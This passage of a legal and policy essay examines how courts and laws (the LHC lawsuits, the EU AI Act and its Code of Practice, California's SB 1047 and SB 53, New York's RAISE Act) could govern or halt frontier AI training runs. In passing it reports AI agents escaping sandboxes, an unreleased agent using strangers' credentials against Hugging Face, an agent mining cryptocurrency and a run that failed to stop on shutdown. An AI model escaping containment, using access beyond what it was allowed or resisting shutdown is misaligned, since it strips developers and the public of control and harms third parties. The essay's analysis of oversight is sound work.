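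A few tonnes of iron affect a small patch of sea for some weeks, so a small fertilisation experiment is much safer than the commercial version and can show whether the larger one would be acceptable. A small training run is also safer than a large one, but it may not reveal abilities that appear only in the larger model. Most frontier training would also not count as legitimate research under the 2010 framework, because the developer expects to profit from the result and often publishes little about its methods.

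### Conditions and prohibitions

An AI version of the contained-use rules might require a developer to notify the regulator of its data centre once, and then of each large training run. Runs in the higher classes would need consent, and the required containment would depend on the class. A 45-day wait need not be ruinous, since it is only slightly longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed pretraining in 2026. A 90-day wait would do much more harm to a developer in a close race, and several such waits during one run would do more still.

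An AI regulator would have a harder task than a regulator in biology. An authority reviewing work on a known pathogen can consult classifications that other countries share, and independent laboratories can study the same microbe. An AI authority would depend heavily on the developer's own tests unless it could examine the model itself. Consent based on an incomplete test could even increase the risk if staff became less careful because an official had approved the run.

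Outright prohibitions are rare in these fields and are usually limited in time or scope. Scientists at Asilomar postponed some experiments until better containment was available. The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked for a halt only until science and regulation were adequate, and they exempted research from the start. The American ban on funding has no end date, but it covers a defined set of outcomes and leaves related research open to review. Such limits also make a rule easier to reconcile with the freedom of research. A government that wanted to forbid some AI training could follow the American approach and prohibit developers from seeking, or running a substantial risk of producing, a specified result, such as a model able to copy itself to outside computers and evade shutdown. It would still need to require tests during training to find out when a developer was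 approaching that result.

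## The Large Hadron Collider cases: courts and an experiment said to risk catastrophe

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) asked judges in the United States and Europe to stop an experiment that they thought could destroy the Earth. They had no rules to rely on like those that legislatures and treaty members wrote for gene laboratories and ocean fertilisation. They lost everywhere, but for different reasons, some of which would matter to anyone who asked a court to stop a training run.

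### Black holes and strangelets

The LHC occupies a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long, about 100 metres beneath the French-Swiss border. It belongs to CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, which had 20 member states at the time. Magnets steer two beams of protons around the ring in opposite directions at almost the speed of light, and physicists study what their collisions produce. Some experiments use lead nuclei instead.

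Critics mainly feared two possible products of the collisions. One was a microscopic black hole that might draw in surrounding matter and grow until it swallowed the planet. The collisions cannot make one under Einstein's theory of gravity, but they might under some speculative theories in which space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at very short distances. The other was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds of quark in ordinary atoms. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might turn each nucleus it touched into more strange matter.

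CERN's management commissioned two safety reviews. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) found no basis for any conceivable threat. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) added newer data and reached the same conclusion.

Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has yet observed directly. Ellis and colleagues therefore also argued, without relying on Hawking radiation, that if colliding particles can form a black hole, it can decay back into such particles. Making a strangelet in such hot collisions would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. Measurements at RHIC, an older American collider, supported this and suggested that strangelets would be even less likely at the LHC's higher energies.

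### The argument from cosmic rays and dense stars

The reviewers also had evidence that did not depend on these theories. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, and some collide with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues estimated that more than 3 × 10²² of these higher-energy rays have struck the planet since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

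The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. At the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that a black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun anyway. A neutral one might pass through both, but not through a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago, but astronomers still observe these stars.

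Strangelets raised the same problem. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the American collider, pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. That argument depended on an assumption about how fast strangelets would move, and later measurements at RHIC supported the assumption.

### The American courts

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the LHC. They argued that the US government had contributed to it without preparing an environmental impact statement. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires such a statement for "major Federal actions" that significantly affect the environment.

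In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the district court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. The court held that this involvement was not a major federal action. It had already rejected a claim based on two European documents about the precautionary principle, because neither was part of U.S. law. The judge acknowledged that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but said it belonged in the political process.

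Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the appeal court held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. To have standing, a claimant must show an injury, a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a court order would help. The court held that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. It also found that the missing environmental statement would not cause the Earth's destruction, and that an order against the US government would not bind CERN, which Wagner had never properly served with the claim. The decision is not a binding precedent.

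Neither court decided whether the LHC was safe. Several physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, submitted a brief on appeal through the Atlantic Legal Foundation. According to the foundation (2009), they did so because they thought Wagner had misread their earlier submission as support for him.

### The request in Strasbourg

A group of mostly German and Austrian critics went to the European Court of Human Rights on 26 August 2008, according to Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights*. They complained against CERN and its 20 member states and asked for interim measures, which are orders that apply while a case is pending. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* reports that the court refused the interim measures three days later, so CERN could go ahead with its planned start on 10 September. The court still had to decide whether the experiment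 violated the right to life, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. That article gives no reasons for the refusal.

The critics were unlikely to win interim measures. The European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2008* records about 3,200 requests for such measures that year. The court granted almost 750, mostly in immigration and asylum cases, where the applicant can usually point to a personal and imminent danger.

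### What the German court required

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, made the more modest request that Germany, as a member state, press CERN to limit the LHC's energy to a level older colliders had already reached, at least until experiments had disproved the warnings. After the administrative courts refused, she complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the government had failed to protect her right to life.

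In its order of 18 February, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2010) found her complaint inadmissible but set a demanding standard for the state. The greater the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before the government must act. Scientists must be able to rule out an apocalyptic outcome for practical purposes. If experts cannot entirely exclude a comprehensible route to catastrophe, the state must take suitable precautions, or refrain from the activity if it is taking part. It must also use the available sources of knowledge and have experts analyse the risk.

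But the duty to act arises only after a claimant has made a coherent case that a danger exists. The court required a claimant to:

- do more than point to isolated warnings or demand that the state disprove them
- answer the existing scientific objections at an adequate technical level
- avoid supporting ideas that contradict the established knowledge of the field
- describe a chain of causes that others can test independently

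The woman met none of these requirements. Some of her supporting ideas were unpublished and not even worked out in outline. The court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", in the words of the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The scale of the disaster she predicted did not excuse this, because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by predicting a terrible enough result.

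The court also accepted that scientific knowledge is never final, but held that society must bear the uncertainty that remains after a responsible assessment. It said judges may check whether the government made such an assessment, but may not choose between scientific theories. The government had met this standard, since even the minority of scientists who thought disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Another challenge failed in North Rhine-Westphalia, where the authorities also relied on the two safety reviews, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

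### How a judge might weigh the case

The American legal scholar Eric Johnson thought courts needed a better way to handle such claims. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he wrote that no lawsuit over the LHC had reached a ruling on the merits and that none seemed likely to. He also expected similar cases about other technologies, including "artificially intelligent machines".

Courts' usual methods work badly in the LHC cases. Judges normally rely on expert witnesses, but Johnson points out that every potential expert on the LHC has a personal stake, whether a career in physics or a fear of dying. Cost-benefit analysis is little help because even a minute probability of the world ending can outweigh any benefit.

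Johnson suggests that the judge examine four ways the safety assessment might have gone wrong: defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. A judge can investigate much of this without knowing whether black holes evaporate. For example, CERN commissioned both safety reviews, and four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in its theory division. This is a good reason for a judge to ask who else had checked the work, though it does not show that the reviewers were wrong, and few outsiders knew enough physics to replace them.

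### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put a similar concern into mathematics. Suppose that a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The overall probability is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

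The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second product is then one in a million, about 1,000 times the risk in the report. The table shows this example first, then variations on it.

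| Risk according to the report | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 9.99% |

The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the 2008 review, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a lecture. When the reported risk is that small, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

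One chance in 1,000 of a flaw is a plausible guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny of those in the top journals. They acknowledge that physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the theory, the model that applies it, or the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

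The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. The third row of the table shows how much the result depends on it, and nobody has a good way to choose between one in 1,000 and one in a million. The formula is therefore more useful as a reason to distrust very small risk estimates than as a way to replace them.

It also shows why a second, independent argument is valuable. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC reviewers argued from the decay of black holes, the survival of the Earth and the survival of dense stars. These arguments share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one of them.

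### A claim to stop a training run

A claimant trying to stop a training run would have better evidence than the collider's critics had. The warnings that the German court dismissed were isolated, whereas leading researchers and some developers worry about losing control of AI. The logs of 2025 and 2026 also record agents escaping their sandboxes, so part of the feared chain of events has already happened and others can examine it.

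The kind of harm alleged would matter. The BVerfG contrasted the LHC with earlier nuclear power cases, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. A claim that AI agents may escape and attack other people's computers now resembles the nuclear cases, whereas a claim that a particular training run may end human life is closer to the black hole claim, because experts dispute whether the danger exists at all. The claimant would need to explain how that run could lead to extinction, and an EU court would probably ask for the same under its rule against purely hypothetical risks.

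The developer could not point to anything like cosmic rays, because nothing like the training of a frontier model happens in nature. Earlier training runs did not end in disaster, but they are evidence only about models with similar abilities, and developers start new runs to exceed those abilities. Physicists had reason to think that strangelets became less likely as energy rose, whereas a more capable agent is likely to do more damage if it escapes.

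Without a natural experiment, a court would depend more heavily on the developer's own safety argument. Johnson's inquiries would help, since a judge does not need to understand machine learning to notice that everyone with a veto over OpenAI's training runs works for OpenAI, or that its staff left a run going after an alert. The formula would also help. Suppose the chance of a harmful escape is one in 10,000 according to a safety case, but there is a one in ten chance that the case rests on a false assumption, which would raise the chance of escape to one in ten. The overall risk is then about 1%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's safety case for its September run did rest on a false assumption about network access.

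In Germany, as under *Tătar*, the government could probably answer such a claim by assessing the risks of frontier training, because judges would then defer to its findings. The court might also prefer limiting training to halting it. The woman from Zurich wanted to keep the LHC at energies that older colliders had reached, and a claimant could ask for a cap on the size of training runs. But total FLOP is only a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas physicists can calculate the energy of a collision precisely.

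It would be harder to show that stopping a training run would prevent the harm. The danger from the LHC lay in the collisions, so leaving the machine off would have removed it completely. Reinforcement learning with tools is partly comparable, because an agent can do damage during the run. But most of the danger from a frontier model comes later, when the model is stolen or used, so a judge could reasonably ask why an order to secure or test it would not be enough.

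An American court would have power over an American developer, which it did not have over CERN. The claimant would still need a law to rely on, and a privately funded training run involves even less federal money than the LHC did. They would also need to show that they faced a credible threat and that an order against one company would reduce it, even though a rival might train a similar model within months. The LHC had no such rival, since its nearest competitor, according to Johnson, reached only a seventh of its energy.

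## The EU AI Act: duties that begin during training

Anyone who asks a court to stop a training run must point to a law that applies to the run. In the EU, that law might be the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models according to how much computing was used to train them, whether or not they have harmed anyone. It gives the European Commission several ways to learn about a training run, but it is much less clear that the Commission could stop one.

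### The threshold and the two-week notice

The strictest rules for models cover those with *systemic risk*. Systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Nobody can measure that risk before the model exists, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is "presumed to have high-impact capabilities", and the rules then apply. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute.

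By a common rule of thumb, total FLOP is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, has about 30 billion weights and would have needed more than 55 trillion fragments to reach the threshold, so the presumption probably did not cover it.

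The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count toward the threshold the computing used for pretraining, later adjustments and generating private synthetic data, including data that the developer discards. They exclude safety tests and the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learns by distillation. A developer might therefore use distillation to produce a very capable model that stays under the threshold.

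Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the market, wherever the company is based. Because companies allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pretraining begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. The notice can therefore arrive before the training run starts or in its first days.

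In the notice, the provider must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. It does not have to show that the training run is safe or wait for an answer before starting. European law is stricter with genetic engineering laboratories, which need written consent before they begin work in the higher risk classes.

A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission will not exempt a model because of safeguards the provider has added or plans to add, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

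### When a model's life begins

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

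The word *development* is the best textual support for applying these duties to training. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that providers should take measures throughout the model's entire lifecycle. According to the European Commission, that lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", so smaller experiments before then do not count. The lifecycle includes everything the provider later does to the model, including reinforcement learning.

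On this interpretation, a developer must protect the copies of the weights saved during pretraining and consider what an agent could do if it escaped its sandbox. The European Commission also counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident, including one in which someone steals the weights or the model itself copies them to an outside system.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and a developer could ask it to reject the Commission's.

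### What the Code of Practice asks

Article 55 is short and general. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to comply in its safety and security chapter. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues as independent experts to draft it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must explain to the Commission's AI Office how it complies by other means. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

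The Act and the Code together produce this timetable for a signatory:

| Time | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Before the large run | Estimates the total FLOP |
| Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Notifies the Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notice | Approves a written safety framework, which it then gives to the AI Office within five business days |
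| During training | Runs lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as a given amount of computing or a new stage; protects the weights |
| After a serious incident | Sends a first report within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment |
| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment, normally with outside testers, and reports the results to the AI Office |

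The Code's strongest provision is Measure 4.2, which, as written, requires signatories to pause a dangerous training run. They will "only proceed with the development" of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce them before it proceeds. Every signatory must assess four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

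In practice the duty is looser, because the company decides what counts as acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, justify them, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. But the full assessment is due only before release. During training, a company may rely on lighter tests at times it chooses, and the AI Office doesn't receive the detailed report until the model is about to be released, when the training run is usually over.

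The Code is more specific about security. A signatory must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of unreleased weights, encrypt the copies, limit who can use them, and isolate the model in a sandbox to reduce the risk that it copies itself out. At a minimum, the signatory must plan for disloyal insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. A leading intelligence service could bring far more than that. The signatory must also defend against any other attackers it expects, which should raise the standard for frontier developers. These duties continue after a training run stops, until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

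### Research and unreleased models

Two exclusions in Article 2 could cancel many of the duties that apply during training. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer makes and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company that plans to sell its model can't easily rely on that exemption. Article 2(8) is broader and exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception for research, development and prototyping.

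The Commission's guidelines apply the duties to companies that are training a model "with a view to placing it on the market", which leaves the exclusion in Article 2(8) to cover experiments that lead to no product. Read alone, Article 2(8) would exempt the training of every new model. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which can require notice before training ends, and it would limit the word *development* in Article 55 to updates to models already on sale. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a provision with almost no effect.

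A developer could reasonably accept that Article 52 is a specific exception but argue that the other duties take effect only on release, when it must show that it assessed the risks properly during training. The Commission could then penalise poor safety work during training if the model later reached the market, but not if the company abandoned the model. The Court of Justice might prefer this compromise because it gives every provision some effect. However, it would leave the Commission unable to intervene during the training run, when intervention would be most useful.

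Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that gets past its network restrictions during training does not fit that definition well, even though the phrase sounds like it describes reinforcement learning with live internet access.

Models that a company only uses internally are the hardest case. According to the European Commission, the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market. Under its guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products might qualify, although the company could argue that its engineers would manage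 without it. If those engineers work in California, it is also hard to say that anyone has supplied the model on the Union market. According to one recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the prototype had its own pretraining run, it could well fall outside the Act. But if OpenAI developed it from the same pretraining run as a model on sale in Europe, the guidelines would treat both as one model with a single lifecycle, and the duties would cover the prototype too. Whether the Act applies to an unreleased model could therefore depend on which weights the company started from.

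### How OpenAI interprets its duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations on frontier models. It is both the public summary that the Code requires and a filing under Californian law. OpenAI published it two days after some of the company's agents used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face. The framework defines systemic risk to include severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of OpenAI's most advanced models, so the company accepts that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside it uses the model.

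The process for managing that risk is narrower. It applies to models that OpenAI has made available to outsiders and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, but for internal models it covers only the risk that a model evades human oversight. The document does not extend the process to the risk that an internal model helps an employee build a weapon. It also says that risk assessment "may" take place during development, whereas the Code requires signatories to assess risk continuously throughout a model's lifecycle.

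The Code and OpenAI's document differ on when to run the lighter tests. The Code's examples include points set by the amount of training compute and the stage of development. OpenAI's examples are the release of an updated model and reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. Neither would require a test in the middle of an ordinary training run. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use". If the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards, but it makes no comparable promise in the document to stop training it.

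This may understate what OpenAI does. The document is a summary, and signatories must give the AI Office their complete framework. OpenAI also paused training twice in the following months and wrote safety-case guidelines for reinforcement learning, neither of which the summary required. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution". Still, OpenAI is one of the leading developers, and the legal duties it described mostly apply at release.

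The provider for EU purposes is OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary whose directors oversee systemic risk. The document does not explicitly give them the power to halt a training run by the American company. A regulator in Brussels could therefore end up negotiating with a board that has no direct control over the training.

### Whether the Commission could halt a run

The main enforcement powers are in Articles 91 to 93. The Commission may demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and then request measures from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

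- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
- steps to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model"

The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns its availability on the market. A company cannot recall a model it has never supplied to anyone. At most, the Commission might tell the company not to release the model in the EU, but the company could keep training it for other markets. The power to demand compliance does not help either, because it does not cover the safety duties in Article 55.

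Only *mitigation measures* could plausibly include a halt. The Act does not define the term, and suspending a run until engineers have repaired the sandbox is an ordinary way to reduce a risk. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya supports a broad interpretation, because it says that the duties should be enforceable through requests for appropriate measures, among other things. But the lawmakers named the most drastic steps they had in mind, and all of them concern the market. A court might doubt that they gave the Commission a power as intrusive as stopping research without mentioning it. The developer would also argue that it is not yet the *provider* of a model it has not released, and that Article 2(8) exempts the run.

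In the earlier example of a French data centre, where agents had twice broken through network restrictions, the AI Office would first have to evaluate the model while it was still in training. The Office would then need evidence of a risk to the Union as a whole, and two minor escapes might not be enough. With that evidence, a request to suspend the agents' work until the sandbox passed a test would stand a fair chance in court.

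The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these articles lets Commission officials shut down the company's computers themselves.

Informal pressure may achieve more. The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, and a company that hopes to sell its next model in Europe has a reason to listen. The AI Office needs enough skilled staff to work with companies this way. When the Code appeared in July 2025, its chairs called for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

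Outsiders have little power to make the Commission act. Companies that build products on a model may file a complaint about its provider, and a panel of scientists may alert the AI Office to a risk. The Act gives no comparable right to a person or business whose computers an agent has attacked.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against a frontier developer or a request concerning a training run. The duty to report incidents applied at the time of OpenAI's July attack, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Both the duty and the fining power were in force by the escape of 20 September, but that escape involved a few questions to a chatbot, which would hardly count as a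 serious incident. The Code would treat it at most as a near miss, which signatories must take into account when they assess risk.

### Whether the Act is precautionary law

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission counts the AI Act among technology laws that take a precautionary approach, and gives the compute threshold as an example. It criticizes such laws for dictating how companies must behave before anything has gone wrong. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief of global affairs, made a related complaint that the Code's measures go far beyond the Act.

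Draghi's description fits the way the Act selects models. The rules apply to a developer because of how much computation it uses, without any finding that its model is dangerous, and the developer must produce evidence to be exempted. This modestly reverses the burden of proof. The European Commission concedes that computation is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and so acknowledges that it is regulating under uncertainty. Samwald and colleagues name the precautionary principle in a recital. They consider it important where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment", and conclude that companies should extrapolate from current trends when they look for risks.

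The American law professor Margot Kaminski classed the draft Act in 2023 as risk regulation, a type of law that usually assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms and tries to manage the consequences. This describes the duties better than Draghi's label does. A developer may start any training run, whatever its size, if it gives notice, tests the model and guards the weights. The Act also aims to promote the use of AI, and its articles on general-purpose models do not mention precaution.

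The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. This legal basis does not exclude precaution. The General Product Safety Regulation has the same basis and expressly requires authorities to take precaution into account, and the pesticide law in *Blaise* rested partly on an earlier version of the same article. Article 114 itself requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety and the environment. EU courts could therefore apply their usual test, which rules out measures based on purely hypothetical risks, to the Commission's decisions under the Act.

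The threshold might become harder to defend under that test as it ages. The chairs of the Code drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, although most would no longer be among the most advanced. The Commission can raise the figure or add other measures of capability, and a precautionary law should allow such changes as knowledge develops. If the Commission did neither, the developer of an unremarkable model would have a good argument that the evidence no longer supported the presumption.

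The market basis matters more for what the EU could add to the Act. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising. It held that Article 114's predecessor did not give the EU a general power to regulate the market, and that the directive went beyond removing real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. Lawmakers can probably justify duties during training as a way to ensure that the models Europeans eventually buy are safe. They would find it much harder to use Article 114 to forbid training a model that its developer never intends to sell.

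## American bills and industry proposals that regulate the start of training

An American state can regulate a dangerous activity on its territory without showing, as the EU must, that the rule helps a market work. California's legislature used that power in August 2024 to pass SB 1047. The bill would have placed duties on a developer "before beginning to initially train" a covered model, according to the legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and neither California nor New York has since enacted a comparable duty.

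### SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a model also had to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion weights would exceed that after training on about 17 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A company that modified someone else's model took on the bill's duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to do so.

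Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. It also had to write a safety protocol and be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined to include stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer would have published how it planned to test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, and filed the same information with the state's attorney general. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

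Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. This would have let a company other than the developer stop the training too.

The bill prohibited using a model commercially or publicly, or making it available for such use, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the text quoted in Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*. It did not prohibit training a dangerous model, so a developer with a safety protocol, good security and a working shutdown switch could have trained any model. If a developer failed to take reasonable care, the attorney general could seek a court order before anyone was hurt, but Mowshowitz explains that fines applied only if the failure had caused or materially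 enabled critical harm. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Legislators in 2024 had almost no record of harm from training. A later analysis by the California Assembly quotes a warning that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible if AI's abilities suddenly jumped. The shutdown duty looks better in hindsight. OpenAI's run of September 2026 did not stop automatically when the company expected it to, and a legal duty to be able to stop a run promptly would have given the company a reason to test the shutdown beforehand. The duty would not have helped with the staff's confusion over whether to stop the run.

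In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

ROME, which was far too small for SB 1047 to cover, supports his point about size. But that is an argument for a wider law, or for a threshold based on tools and network access, not for having no law. His point about deployment is a fair criticism of the limits on release, but a much weaker one of the duties before training, because a thief can take the weights, and an agent can escape, before anyone has decided what the model is for.

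### Disclosure in California and New York, and proof of safety in Hawaii

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'" and did not endorse a particular bill. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047.

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so its legal status can change on the first day of a run. But it doesn't have to file documents, run tests or wait before it starts training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and how they assess catastrophic risk before releasing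 a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, a phrase OpenAI repeats in its governance framework. The duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must report actual catastrophes and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but they must report theft of weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agent injured nobody on 20 September, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report. The law is meant to give early warning, but it may not require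 developers to report this kind of event, which has given the most warning so far.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it to more closely match California's law. The amended law drops that prohibition but still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

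Disclosure depends heavily on the company's good faith. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. He worries that developers will submit one version for the law and follow another. The think tank IAPS is more hopeful, arguing in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that regular, detailed reports may be one of the few ways to find risks from internal use before they cause harm, because outsiders can see so little of what companies do with their best models.

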